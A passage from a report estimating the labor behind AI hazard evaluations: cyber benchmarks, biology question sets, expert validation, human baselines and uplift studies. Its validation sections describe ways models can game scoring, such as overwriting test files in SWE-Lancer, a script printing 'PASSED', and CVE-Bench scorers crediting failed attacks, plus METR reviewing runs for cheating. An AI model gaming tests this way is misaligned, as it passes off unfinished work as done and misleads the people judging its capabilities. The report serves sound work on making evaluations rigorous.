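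AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while several of its teams tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring of tests and reconsidered the design of the tests. It could resume most of its testing only around the end of September. AISI does not say how many hours the work took, but such a pause delays every evaluation that depends on the same infrastructure, including those that are otherwise ready.

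Cutting off the internet completely is simpler, and AISI did so for Zero Energy. But the model then lacks a tool that a real attacker would have, which may lower its score.

### Labor and realism compared

| Source of tasks | Work left for the builder | Labor or calendar time | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition challenges, such as Cybench | Package existing challenges and check that they work | Probably the least, because the system and solution already exist | Low: small systems, usually with no defenders |
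| Real vulnerabilities, as in CVE-Bench and BountyBench | Install the software and write the exploit, scorer and sometimes a patch | 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability in CVE-Bench; up to tens of hours per addition in BountyBench | Medium: real software, but usually one application at a time |
| Purpose-built networks, such as Zero Energy | Design, build and secure many connected machines | Five months for one network; staff numbers unknown | Highest: many machines and security controls, though no active defenders so far |

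For a small team, building tasks from real vulnerabilities is probably the best compromise. The software and its flaws already exist, several people can work in parallel, and one bad task doesn't affect the others. But tasks built on separate applications can't show whether a model could use one successful attack to reach the next machine.

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically combined existing vulnerable applications into 1,148 small networks. In 24.5% to 47% of the runs where an AI agent broke into the first machine, it failed to complete the rest of the attack. A test that stopped at the first machine would have counted these runs as successes. A developer that wants to know whether a model could attack a whole company therefore has good reason to pay for at least a few networks, even if each takes several person-months to build.

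### Scarce skills and the contrast with biology

The skills needed depend on the target. To reproduce a flaw in a web application, someone has to understand unfamiliar code, work out what a patch changed and write a reliable exploit. University researchers built most of CVE-Bench and BountyBench, so a team can apparently find or train people to do this without hiring any of the few top specialists.

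Browser exploits are harder. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 bug of the kind in ExploitBench. An expert who can produce one in under 100 hours would earn more from the reward than from building test items at $100 an hour.

Building realistic networks takes people who know how companies set up and defend their systems. Ghanem thought there were few suitable cyber ranges partly because these people were busy defending real networks. Even security teams often lack a good copy of their own network to practice on, because they would rather spend the time making the real one safer.

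Written biology questions need little infrastructure, but specialists have to agree on the answers. In cybersecurity, a builder can run the exploit to see whether it works, so there is much less need for a panel. Specialists instead spend their time installing software, writing scorers and finding out why something that used to work has stopped working. Laboratory-automation tasks, such as those in ABC-Bench, are in between because they need both biological knowledge and a simulator.

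A cyber test with automatic scoring takes little human time to repeat, unlike a biology test with open-ended answers that experts must grade, but the computing can be expensive. Zhu and colleagues ran CVE-Bench for less than $100, while Lee and Brumley's main test of Claude Mythos Preview cost an average of about $204 per attempt, or roughly $25,000 for three attempts at each of the 41 bugs.

Cyber tasks may also go out of date sooner than the five years Ackerman and colleagues wanted their biological tasks to last. Builders of cyber tasks often prefer recent vulnerabilities, partly because a model is less likely to have read about them in training. In BountyBench, 85% of the bounties became public in 2024 or 2025. Zhang and colleagues say they will need to keep adding newly disclosed vulnerabilities to keep up with changes in the systems, and each will need its own exploit, patch and set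 of checks.

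## Checking answers and removing dangerous information

A reference exploit proves that a cyber task has a solution, but not that the instructions are clear or that the scoring program will reject a failed attack. A written biology question has no comparable proof that its answer is correct. People other than the author therefore have to check each item for errors and settle any disagreements. They also have to decide whether the item itself would help an attacker.

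### Reviewing and solving items

The quickest check is for a second specialist to read the item with its answer key, but a reader who already knows the intended answer can easily miss another that fits equally well. Having the specialist solve the item without the key takes longer but is a better test. If the specialist gets a different answer, the key may be wrong or the wording unclear, and someone has to find out which.

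The person checking a question should know the question writer's field well but not share all of the writer's sources and habits. This is presumably why Li and colleagues had at least two experts from different organizations check each WMDP question. Wintermute and colleagues relied on internal peer review for BioSecBench-Refusal, which is easier to arrange but less independent.

Some teams add more rounds of review. The 542 prompts in *BioTIER* (2026) test whether models refuse dangerous biological requests while still answering legitimate ones. They went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then wrote more prompts to fill gaps in coverage, and these had to pass the same reviews. Even with one reader per round, the accepted prompts would have needed 1,626 readings, or about 136 hours at five minutes each.

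Solving an agentic task independently takes much more work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a set of general programming tasks. Whenever an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its reference solution attempted it from the new text alone. The team kept the edit only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests. The same check would be labor-intensive for cyber tasks, because preparing and reproducing one CVE-Bench exploit took 5 to 24 hours, and a second person starting without the answer could need about as long.

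### Unclear items and disagreements

A model can fail an ambiguous item even when it has done what the author asked. In one of the programming tasks, models followed an instruction to use a folder's name and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The reference solution removed the ending, and the instructions didn't mention this. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of their 731 tasks. In 141 of the 480, the main problem was a test that required something missing from the instructions.

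A team can fix such a mismatch by adding the missing requirement to the instructions or by making the test more lenient. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two repairs of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The company Z.ai changed the instructions to include what the test checked. Terminal-Bench's maintainers more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the model what the test checks gives away part of the answer. Changing the test is probably better for hazard evaluations, since a hint could make a model look more capable than it is, but it requires an engineer who can make the test accept more correct solutions without accepting wrong ones.

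When reviewers disagree about whether an item is faulty, someone has to decide. Dan and colleagues had 23 contracted engineers examine every reported fault and judge whether it was real, partly real or mistaken, citing the relevant line of the task. The most serious reports got a second independent review and then a third from the project team. The engineers rejected the reports on 45 of 200 tasks, which prevented unnecessary repairs.

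For a biology question, the adjudicator has to be another specialist or a panel. The rubrics for open-ended questions need the same attention. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long biological questions whose rubrics the company wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. OpenAI compared its automatic grader's marks with those of one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted both the rubric and the grader. One expert may not be enough, since Anthropic's three chemists gave the same model very different ratings.

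### Scoring that accepts failures

A clear and correct item can still give credit for the wrong thing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two requirements for avoiding this. Task validity means a model can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the model has completed the task. Of the ten popular agentic benchmarks they examined, seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity.

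One of the ten was τ-bench, which tests customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counts the task as passed if the booking database is unchanged. A program that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, a model could score 100% without solving any of them by overwriting the test files.

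An engineer can catch some of these faults with little effort by running the reference solution, which should always pass, and an empty answer, which should always fail. Every task in Dan and colleagues' final set met both conditions. But these runs would have missed at least one loophole the team knew about. Under the original scoring setup, a script that replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" got full marks without editing any source code. The team now grades each answer in a fresh copy of the environment. Finding such loopholes takes someone who will deliberately try to cheat, ideally an engineer who did not write the scorer.

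A model can also pass a cyber task without reaching the intended flaw. CyberGym asks models to write an input that triggers a known software flaw, and an attempt passes if the input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) identifies 39 passing attempts that had not reached the intended flaw, even though the audit had found no inconsistencies in the tasks' descriptions and software. Recognizing these cases takes a security specialist because they are scored like any other pass.

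Repairs need checking too, because replacing the repaired version of a program with a later one, for instance, can bring in unrelated changes. The same audit recommends testing each repaired task with inputs that should pass and inputs that should fail, and rebuilding or removing any task whose target remains uncertain.

### How yield affects checking time

Validators have to read drafts that will never reach the final set, so their hours depend on the number of drafts written:

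checking hours = (items kept ÷ yield) × validators per draft × hours per check

Suppose a team wants 100 items and has two validators spend half an hour each on every draft. Checking would take 100 hours if every draft survived. If about 64% survived, as in the virology test, the team would have to check about 155 drafts, which would take 155 hours, or one person-month. If 14% survived, as in the bacterial benchmark, it would have to check about 690 drafts, which would take 690 hours, or 4.3 person-months.

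A team can reduce the number of checks by giving the second validator only the drafts that pass the first check. Checking 200 drafts twice would take 400 checks. If the first validator rejected 80 drafts, the second would read only 120, for a total of 320 checks. But the second validator has to wait for the first, though working in batches would shorten the wait.

At least two experts checked the quality of each of WMDP's 4,157 original questions, for a total of at least 8,314 checks. Two more experts judged the sensitivity of each of its roughly 1,900 biology and chemistry questions, adding about 3,900 checks. At an assumed five minutes each, these checks would take about 1,000 hours, or 6.3 person-months, not counting checks of questions the team rejected. That is about half of the 2,000 hours that WMDP's stated budget could have paid for at $100 an hour.

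Unusually, Dan and colleagues published their hours. Their engineers spent 404 hours (2.5 person-months) on the 200 tasks with reported faults, or about two hours per task. These were programming tasks, so the figure is a better guide for agentic cyber tasks than for biology questions.

### Screening for dangerous information

Reviewers can settle whether an answer is correct by majority vote, but Li and colleagues let a single expert exclude a question as sensitive. They asked specialists to flag any WMDP question that seemed sensitive in their own view of the risks, and immediately excluded the flagged questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so only those subjects got the two additional reviewers. The team held back 122 biology questions, about 7% of the biology questions it would otherwise have published.

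A veto makes sense because wrongly excluding a harmless question does much less damage than publishing a dangerous one. The team loses perhaps half an hour's work on the excluded question and can still use it privately, but nobody can reliably withdraw a dangerous question after publication. However, reviewers with different views of the risks will disagree about which questions to exclude. The questions they flag may also tend to be the most practical and demanding ones, so a cautious panel could leave a set that is safe to publish but too easy to be informative.

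The reviewers have to know enough about weapons-related work to recognize a dangerous detail, and the team has to trust them with it. A single item is dangerous if its answer supplies a missing step. The problem is harder to notice when several items are harmless separately but together explain a procedure. Reviewers who see one item at a time can't catch this, so someone has to read the nearly finished set as a whole.

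Legal review also tends to come late. Outside lawyers helped Li and colleagues assess whether publishing WMDP would comply with two sets of American export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations cover a wider range of goods and technology, including many with both civilian and military uses. These rules can apply when a team shares controlled information with a colleague abroad, so a team with members in other countries may need legal advice before it circulates drafts. Li's co-authors included people at institutions in India and Japan.

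A lawyer who is not a biologist or chemist will need a specialist to explain what a question reveals and whether the information is already public. Suppose the lawyers take three weeks to review a finished set and ask for changes to 20 questions. The question writers must then revise those questions, and the validators and sensitivity reviewers must check them again. The extra labor might be only a few dozen hours, but it could delay the release by a month or more. A security review by a government agency or an AI developer could cause a similar delay, since the people allowed to approve a release usually have other work.

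Teams can shorten the wait by agreeing on forbidden topics before drafting begins and by screening items in batches. A developer can also test its own models on a set privately while lawyers are still deciding what the public can see. This is harder for an outside group, which may have to send its questions to several companies to test their models.

Test developers can also publish part of a test. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical details under pressure, allows for a release that replaces sensitive prompts and answers with redacted text. The records keep their identifiers and labels so that other researchers can reproduce the statistics. Preparing and checking the redacted version takes work, and the team must also check a private or redacted set more thoroughly because outsiders can't find errors in questions they can't read. By contrast, Terminal-Bench's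 maintainers directly adopted four repairs from Z.ai's public audit.

### The faults in CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench's builders had reproduced each vulnerability themselves, but some of their scoring programs still gave credit for failed attacks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found these faults when they applied their checklist to the benchmark. The people who led the audit had also built CVE-Bench, so they already knew the code, which an outside auditor would have needed time to learn.

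The most serious fault was in scoring attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause and timing the response. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log, so a model could be credited with a success by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. The revised scorer requires the model to retrieve specific data. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that this change affected nine of the 40 tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

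The audit paper reports the reduction in percentage points. But nine tasks make up only 22.5% of the 40-task set, so this fix alone cannot have lowered the overall score by 32.5 points. The figure may come from a subset of the tasks or include variation between runs. Either way, the original score greatly overstated a model's skill at this kind of attack.

In another three tasks, the model was supposed to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so the model could pass by contacting it directly. The team noticed because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept passing a task that should have been hard. After the fix, success rates fell by up to 10%.

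Zhu and colleagues also fixed two tasks that treated a failed login as a success and one that let attackers open an administrator's page without a password. Three other tasks used the same version of one application, so the team restricted each task to its own vulnerability. Together, the faults could have affected up to 18 of the 40 tasks, depending on how much they overlapped.

Version 2.0 included the repairs. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a later version, 2.1, which also has 40 tasks, to test hacking agents that revise their own instructions and tools. Repairing a public test is only useful if the people reporting scores switch to the new version.

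### BioEVAL's unfinished review

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) collected 380 multiple-choice questions from 22 research groups. It is a general bioengineering test, not a hazard evaluation, but its questions needed similar specialists. The head of each group reviewed its questions, and then a central team checked them for problems such as duplicates, missing explanations and answer-key errors. Most questions went through at least one or two rounds of revision.

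The organizers also planned to have several experts from other groups review the questions in each field. They included only fields with at least two participating groups to make this possible. They did not finish the review before testing 21 models.

Afterwards, they picked the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They mixed the two groups and asked experts to keep, revise or remove each question, without telling them how the models had done. A question counted as settled if it had at least three votes and two-thirds of the voters agreed on whether it needed any change. Questions that split the experts went back for revision.

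| Questions audited | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest for the models | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 answered correctly by every model | 15 | 5 | 0 |

When nearly every model got a question wrong, experts often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear phrases such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. Some of the failures therefore reflected faults in the test rather than limits on the models' knowledge. These questions had already passed two stages of review, which supports Li and colleagues' rule that validators should come from different organizations.

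The audit found 21 of 40 questions faulty, but the share across all of BioEVAL may differ because the organizers chose questions from the extremes of difficulty. Even the 20 easy questions were not a random sample, because the organizers took the first 20 of 31 from a list ordered partly alphabetically by laboratory. Five of those 20 needed revision, even though every model had chosen the expected answer. Ye and colleagues removed the 21 faulty questions and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359, but 340 of those had not been audited.

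Finishing the review would not have taken much labor. Three votes on each of the 380 questions would be 1,140 votes. At an assumed ten minutes each, they would take 190 hours, or 1.2 person-months, which is less than nine hours for each of the 22 groups. Getting specialists in many laboratories to do it before the models were tested was probably harder.

### Reviewing every item or a sample

When resources are limited, Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend using a sample to estimate the effect of unavoidable faults. Suppose a team has 400 multiple-choice questions and two validators each spend half an hour on every question. Checking all 400 takes 400 hours, while checking a random sample of 50 takes 50 hours. If five of the 50 are faulty, the best estimate for the whole set is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. The whole set would probably contain between 13 and 87 faulty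 questions, of which the team would have identified only five.

Checking only a sample of the questions can be enough for a large set that researchers use to track general progress. One bad question in 400 changes the score by a quarter of a percentage point, and the team can publish the estimated error rate with the results. The team should check a random sample first, because it gives an unbiased estimate of that rate. They can then spend extra time on questions with surprising results, as Ye and colleagues did.

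Targeted checks can miss many faults. Dan and colleagues' last two automated audits, with human reviewers, found possible faults in 200 of the 731 programming tasks. A final review of the whole set then led to changes in 340 more. Most of these changes were to the grading files, but 116 were to the instructions. At two hours per task, the original engineers would have needed about nine person-months to examine all 731 tasks as closely as they examined the 200. The final review was presumably quicker per task.

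Full review before use is easier to justify when the test set is small, because each task has a large effect on the score (2.5 percentage points in CVE-Bench). It is also justified when a score near some threshold will decide whether a developer adds safeguards. Scoring that accepts failed attacks may lead to unnecessary restrictions. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can make a dangerous model look safe, which is the worse mistake. For agentic tasks, the team should check every scoring method especially carefully, because a fault in one method can affect many tasks, as the database fault did.

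Repairing a test after models have been run on it works best for written questions. Ye and colleagues could drop the bad questions and recalculate the scores from answers they already had. If a repair changes the wording of a question or the environment of an agentic task, the team has to run the models again before it can compare the new scores with the old ones. By then, a developer may already have released a model on the basis of the faulty result.

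Screening only a sample of questions for dangerous information is not defensible if the full set will be public. If a team screens 50 questions and publishes 400, any dangerous question among the other 350 is available to everyone, and a later correction will not remove copies already made.

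## Testing on human experts and piloting on models

Even a well-checked item gives a score that is hard to interpret without a human comparison. On the ABC-Bench task whose prompt Liu and colleagues withheld, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 out of 1, while 13 qualified biologists averaged 0.22. The average alone is misleading, because about six of the 13 did at least as well as the model. A developer also needs to know the spread of human scores, and measuring that takes more than one or two people per task.

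### Choosing the people and the conditions

The labor in a human baseline depends mainly on three numbers:

baselining hours = items × attempts per item × hours per attempt

For *LabOPBench* (2026), a general test of laboratory decision-making, five people at each level of training answered the same 100 questions. At an assumed three minutes per question, each group would need 25 person-hours. If five people each spent five hours on each of 100 agentic tasks, they would need 2,500 person-hours, or 15.6 person-months. This is one reason to keep agentic tests small, or to have each person attempt only a few tasks.

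Liu and colleagues note that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. The right comparison depends on the threat model. If a developer fears that a model could replace world-class specialists, a baseline of recent graduates won't help much. If the worry is that a model could help novices, the developer also needs to know how novices do unaided. Each additional group requires a full baseline of its own.

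How a team pays baseliners also affects the results. A flat fee gives them little reason to keep improving an answer that is good enough. Hourly pay rewards slow work, and a bonus for success can encourage people to abandon hard tasks for easier ones. The team also has to stop baseliners from using AI, since otherwise the human score would partly measure a model. This has become harder now that search engines show AI-written answers.

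### The 175 hours behind ABC-Bench

Biologists spent 175 person-hours, or 1.1 person-months, on the three ABC-Bench tasks. Liu and colleagues scored 12 submissions for a DNA-design task, 13 for the withheld task and nine for the robot script. They excluded two more as incomplete.

With a five-hour limit, the 34 scored submissions could account for at most 170 hours, so the total probably includes the two incomplete ones. The average attempt would then have taken about 4.9 hours. Many of the biologists must have been close to the limit, and some might have done better with more time.

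Participants were paid $200 per finished task, or $40 an hour if they used all five hours. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, the same work would have cost $17,500. The pay seems low for people with doctorates and programming experience, although Liu and colleagues do not blame it for the low scores.

Liu and colleagues suspect that motivation varied. Payment depended on "reasonable effort", not on the score. They think early feedback would have led some biologists to spend less time on background research and more on checking their work. Staff already had to approve each submission before a biologist could start the next task, so adding a few comments might have taken little extra work.

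Liu and colleagues also blamed the unfamiliar coding format, which was probably a bigger problem. They corrected simple errors such as wrong indentation before scoring, but some submissions still contained faulty programming logic.

The scores on the DNA-design task fit this explanation. The published averages and percentiles imply that about seven of the 12 biologists scored zero or close to it, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. The low scorers seem to be the people who didn't get a script to work. Every model beat the median biologist, but that biologist scored close to zero.

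The team told baseliners not to use AI and checked for it by comparing their submissions with answers from AI models. Some baseliners worked through Upwork, a freelance marketplace that also took screenshots while they worked.

The physical check on the robot task needed a human assistant, who gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit, webcam photographs of the robot, and a list of which wells held which materials. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the script. If the script did not compile, the assistant pasted the error message back and asked for a correction. One attempt was usually enough to fix it. The team then confirmed the three successful runs by sequencing the DNA.

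The model did better in the laboratory exercise than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues think this was because it did not always check its work thoroughly in simulation, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the script compiled. The model succeeded in all three attempts, but with so few attempts its success rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval starts at about 29%. No biologists did the same exercise for comparison, and the hours it took are unpublished.

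### Timing people on software and cyber tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also recorded how long people took to do the tasks in HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. With these times, METR can estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is easier to relate to real work than the percentage of items completed.

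The timings in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took 2,529 hours of labor, or 15.8 person-months, across more than 800 attempts at HCAST and two related task sets. Attempts at the shortest tasks took only seconds, so nearly all the hours went into 558 attempts at the longer ones, an average of about 4.5 hours each. Only 286 of these succeeded, so METR needed nearly nine hours of work for each success.

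One of the paper's authors later said that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, and had also spent money on infrastructure and payments for new tasks. If the $150,000 covers the same attempts, it comes to about $59 an hour, almost 50% more than the ABC-Bench rate.

People failed METR's tasks for many reasons unrelated to the tasks' difficulty. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein mentions broken infrastructure, boredom, and people being assigned tasks that required a tool they had never used. METR's bonuses for success also gave people a reason to quit early. METR therefore used only successful attempts to calculate how long each task takes.

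This choice probably makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains the problem. Most attempts effectively ended at eight hours, so a task that takes people anywhere from one to 100 hours would get about the same time estimate as one that takes one to 10 hours.

The contributor trusted the estimated times even less. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked human baselines, including the contributor's own. It relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest but dislikes the incentive. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which can't be right.

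When the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks whose times were estimated, METR's trend in AI progress hardly changed. Errors in those times matter more if a developer adds safeguards once a model can do, say, a ten-hour cyber task, because a few inaccurate times near the threshold could affect the decision.

Completion times also depend on how well people know the software. METR gave outside contractors five problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The contractors' times may be more useful for cyber evaluations, because an attacker usually starts without inside knowledge of the target.

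Rein says longer tasks require more specialized people and cost more, and that attempts at them fail more often. If a task takes 40 hours and half the attempts fail after running the full time, three successful timings would take about 240 hours, or 1.5 person-months, and cost roughly $14,000 at $59 an hour. Even so, Rein thought creating the tasks cost more than timing people on them. METR now warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

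### Running the pilot

The first step in a pilot is to get the model working properly in the test environment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this process for a finished set of tasks. Staff connect to the model, try it on a small development set and choose the software that gives it access to tools. They then run it six times on each task in the main set, or about 1,000 runs in total.

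The runs should in theory take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because infrastructure fails and some tasks need repairs. Staff then check whether the model had enough computing budget and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review each flagged run. If 5% of the runs needed review and three people spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take 50 hours. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A new set of tasks would probably take longer because nobody would have found its faults yet.

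Reading transcripts can reveal problems that scores would not. Liu and colleagues noticed that models working on the robot task kept trying to read the DNA-assembly kit's manual, but their web tool couldn't retrieve it. The biologists had been able to open it online, so the team put a copy in the models' environment.

The team also rewrote the prompts several times to get the best performance from the models. The biologists had worked from an early version with more hints about the method. Later models did better with fewer hints, so the published scores for people and models are based on somewhat different instructions. Repeating the baseline would have taken up to 175 more hours. Finishing a first pilot before paying baseliners is therefore usually better, if the schedule allows it.

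A team should be careful about dropping items because of how models scored. If it keeps only the items that today's models fail, the set will make those models look weaker than they are. METR avoided this with its shortest tasks by writing 71 before running any model on them. It then removed five that more than one person had failed.

When prompts are open-ended, experts have to grade the pilot responses. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has 1,010 prompts and no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues ran three versions of the set on one openly available model and combined the responses from two of them. They then removed duplicates, refusals and obvious nonsense, including a few responses about Brussels sprouts instead of the bacterium brucella. This left 942 responses to grade.

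Fifteen experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations each graded about 200 to 400 responses. They rated every response on five scales:

- accuracy
- completeness
- novelty
- how likely a user would be to accept it
- how dangerous it would be if made public

This comes to 3,000 to 6,000 gradings, or about three to six per response. If each takes five minutes, the grading would take 250 to 500 hours, or 1.6 to 3.1 person-months, for each model tested. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* suggests that software could do some of this work.

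The grading software also caused problems. Twelve experts used a tool that showed all the responses at once and found it hard to navigate. The other three tried a prototype that showed one response at a time, but it skipped some, and all three eventually switched to the older tool. The team had prepared backup copies in case this happened and could transfer the grades already entered, so the experts did not have to start again.

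The experts also disagreed. For each response, the team discarded any score that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the median. Discarding these scores changed the medians by less than 2%, so it probably made little difference to the result, but it removed some of the evidence of disagreement. The alternative was to have the experts discuss their scores until they converged, which Ackerman and colleagues said would have taken more time and money.

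The analysis also needs checking. The pilot's report gives 47.6% as the share of responses that crossed the lower threshold on one combined measure of risk, but its breakdown gives at least 75.9% for each of the nine categories. An overall share cannot be lower than the share in every category, so either a figure is wrong or the definition changed between the two calculations.

### Red-team exercises

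Ackerman and colleagues say that grading the bacterial prompts takes "far lower" resources than red teaming, but they don't give hours for either. A rough comparison is possible using a larger study by some of the same researchers, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Amazon ran the study with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Non-experts played attackers in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

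To recruit participants, the organizers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. Staff checked every registrant by hand because each participant needed a little relevant education but not too much. At an assumed five minutes each, these checks would have taken at least 167 hours. The study ended up with 527 usable participants, about one for every 13 people invited.

Some participants planned with only a search engine, and others had an AI model from the start. A third group of 178 planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. If the first day lasted six hours and the second lasted four, the participants would have worked about 3,900 hours, or 24 person-months.

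They produced roughly 700 plans. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether a model had helped, and one or two more experts rated it if the scores were too far apart. That makes 2,800 to 4,200 ratings, shared among 67 experts. If each rating took half an hour, the grading would add about 1,400 to 2,100 hours, or 9 to 13 person-months. Gupta and colleagues say relying on human graders makes such studies expensive and hard to scale.

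The biology part of the study is the fairest comparison with the bacterial pilot. On the same assumptions, its 139 participants and their graders would have put in about 8.6 to 9.8 person-months, roughly three to six times the labor of grading the bacterial prompts. Ackerman and colleagues' claim therefore seems right, at least for a controlled exercise of this size. The extra labor is mainly the time participants spend writing the plans that experts then read.

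A small exercise takes much less work but may be inconclusive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one in which people had five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory project with one of two models. There were few participants and one scored very differently from the rest, so the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Experts also had to design the grading rubric so that it would not help an attacker, which takes labor even in a small study.

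Developers seldom publish the hours spent on informal red teaming, in which a few specialists question a model as they see fit. It could take much less time than either of these exercises. Without a comparison group, it shows what a skilled user can get from a model but gives little evidence of how much better the model is than a search engine.

### Uplift studies on computers and in laboratories

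Some uplift studies reuse existing test items. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background worked through several written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming skills attempted agentic tasks, including ABC-Bench. Most of the 47 did only one task. If each took the five hours allowed in ABC-Bench's own baseline, they would have worked 235 hours, or about 1.5 person-months. Reusing items saves the labor of writing them, but the results still cover only work people can do at a computer.

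Testing hands-on skills requires a physical laboratory. The largest such study so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the study.

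The study ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, or 142 person-months. Even at an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would have been about $450,000. This excludes the laboratory, materials, safety training and staff.

Much of the additional labor went into keeping the comparison fair. The two groups worked in separate spaces on computers and phones supplied by the study. The organizers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results, and blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask a friend. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them before other staff assessed them, so the assessors did not know who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and a separate committee checked who had attended enough sessions.

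The main result was still inconclusive. Before the study, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. Only nine people did, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pilot testing and expert advice had made the tasks seem easier than they were, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots.

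The researchers learned more by dividing the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps, which suggests that the models helped somewhat even though they did not increase the number of people who finished. Recording intermediate steps takes some extra work, but far less than recruiting hundreds more participants.

The available models also changed during the study. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and participants could switch to them. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session. Such a study can inform general judgments about risk, but it takes too long to inform a decision about whether to release the model being tested.

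| Exercise | People or attempts | Estimated labor | Work needed for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench human baseline | 36 attempts by biologists | 1.1 person-months | None, unless the tasks change |
| METR's task timings | Over 800 attempts | 15.8 person-months | None, until models need longer tasks |
| Bacterial benchmark pilot, grading only | 15 experts | 1.6 to 3.1 person-months | Grade all the new responses |
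| Gupta and colleagues' planning exercise | 527 participants and 67 graders | 33 to 37 person-months | Recruit new participants and grade their plans |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory study | 153 participants | 142 person-months, participants only | Repeat most of the study |

A human baseline adds to the initial work of building a question set, but developers can compare later models with the same human scores. In an uplift study, people have to use each new model, so most of the labor recurs. A developer might reuse the results of the group without AI for a while, as long as the tasks, the participants' backgrounds and the available search tools stayed much the same.

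Running a laboratory study the size of Hong and colleagues' every six months, the interval Ho and Berg suggested, would take about 280 person-months of participants' time a year. Smaller studies that measure steps more carefully are probably more practical, although they could miss a modest effect.

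## A worked estimate of person-months and calendar time

Most teams will build a set of questions or agentic tasks, not run a laboratory study on the scale of Hong and colleagues'. The figures from the earlier stages are enough for a rough budget for either kind of set. In person-hours, the labor is:

H = (N/y)(w + rc) + Nbt + F

N is the number of items in the final set and y is the yield, so N/y is the number of drafts. An author spends w hours on each draft, and r validators spend c hours each checking it. For the human baseline, b people attempt each final item for t hours each. F is fixed work, which changes little with the number of items.

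The yield affects only the first term, provided the team finishes checking before it pays baseliners. F has to cover the threat model, recruitment, the scoring program, the pilot and project management. If specialists also screen each draft for dangerous information, the team can count them as extra validators. The formula omits the time experts later spend grading open-ended answers and the time needed for repairs after release.

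The table gives the inputs for a set of written biology questions and a set of cyber tasks. Most are assumptions.

| Input | Biology set | Cyber set |
|---|---|---|
| N, final items | 300, assumed (close to the virology test's 322) | 40, as in CVE-Bench |
| y, yield | 0.5, assumed | 0.8, assumed |
| w, writing or building hours per draft | 4, assumed | 5 to 24, from Zhu and colleagues |
| r, validators per draft | 2, the minimum for WMDP | 2, assumed |
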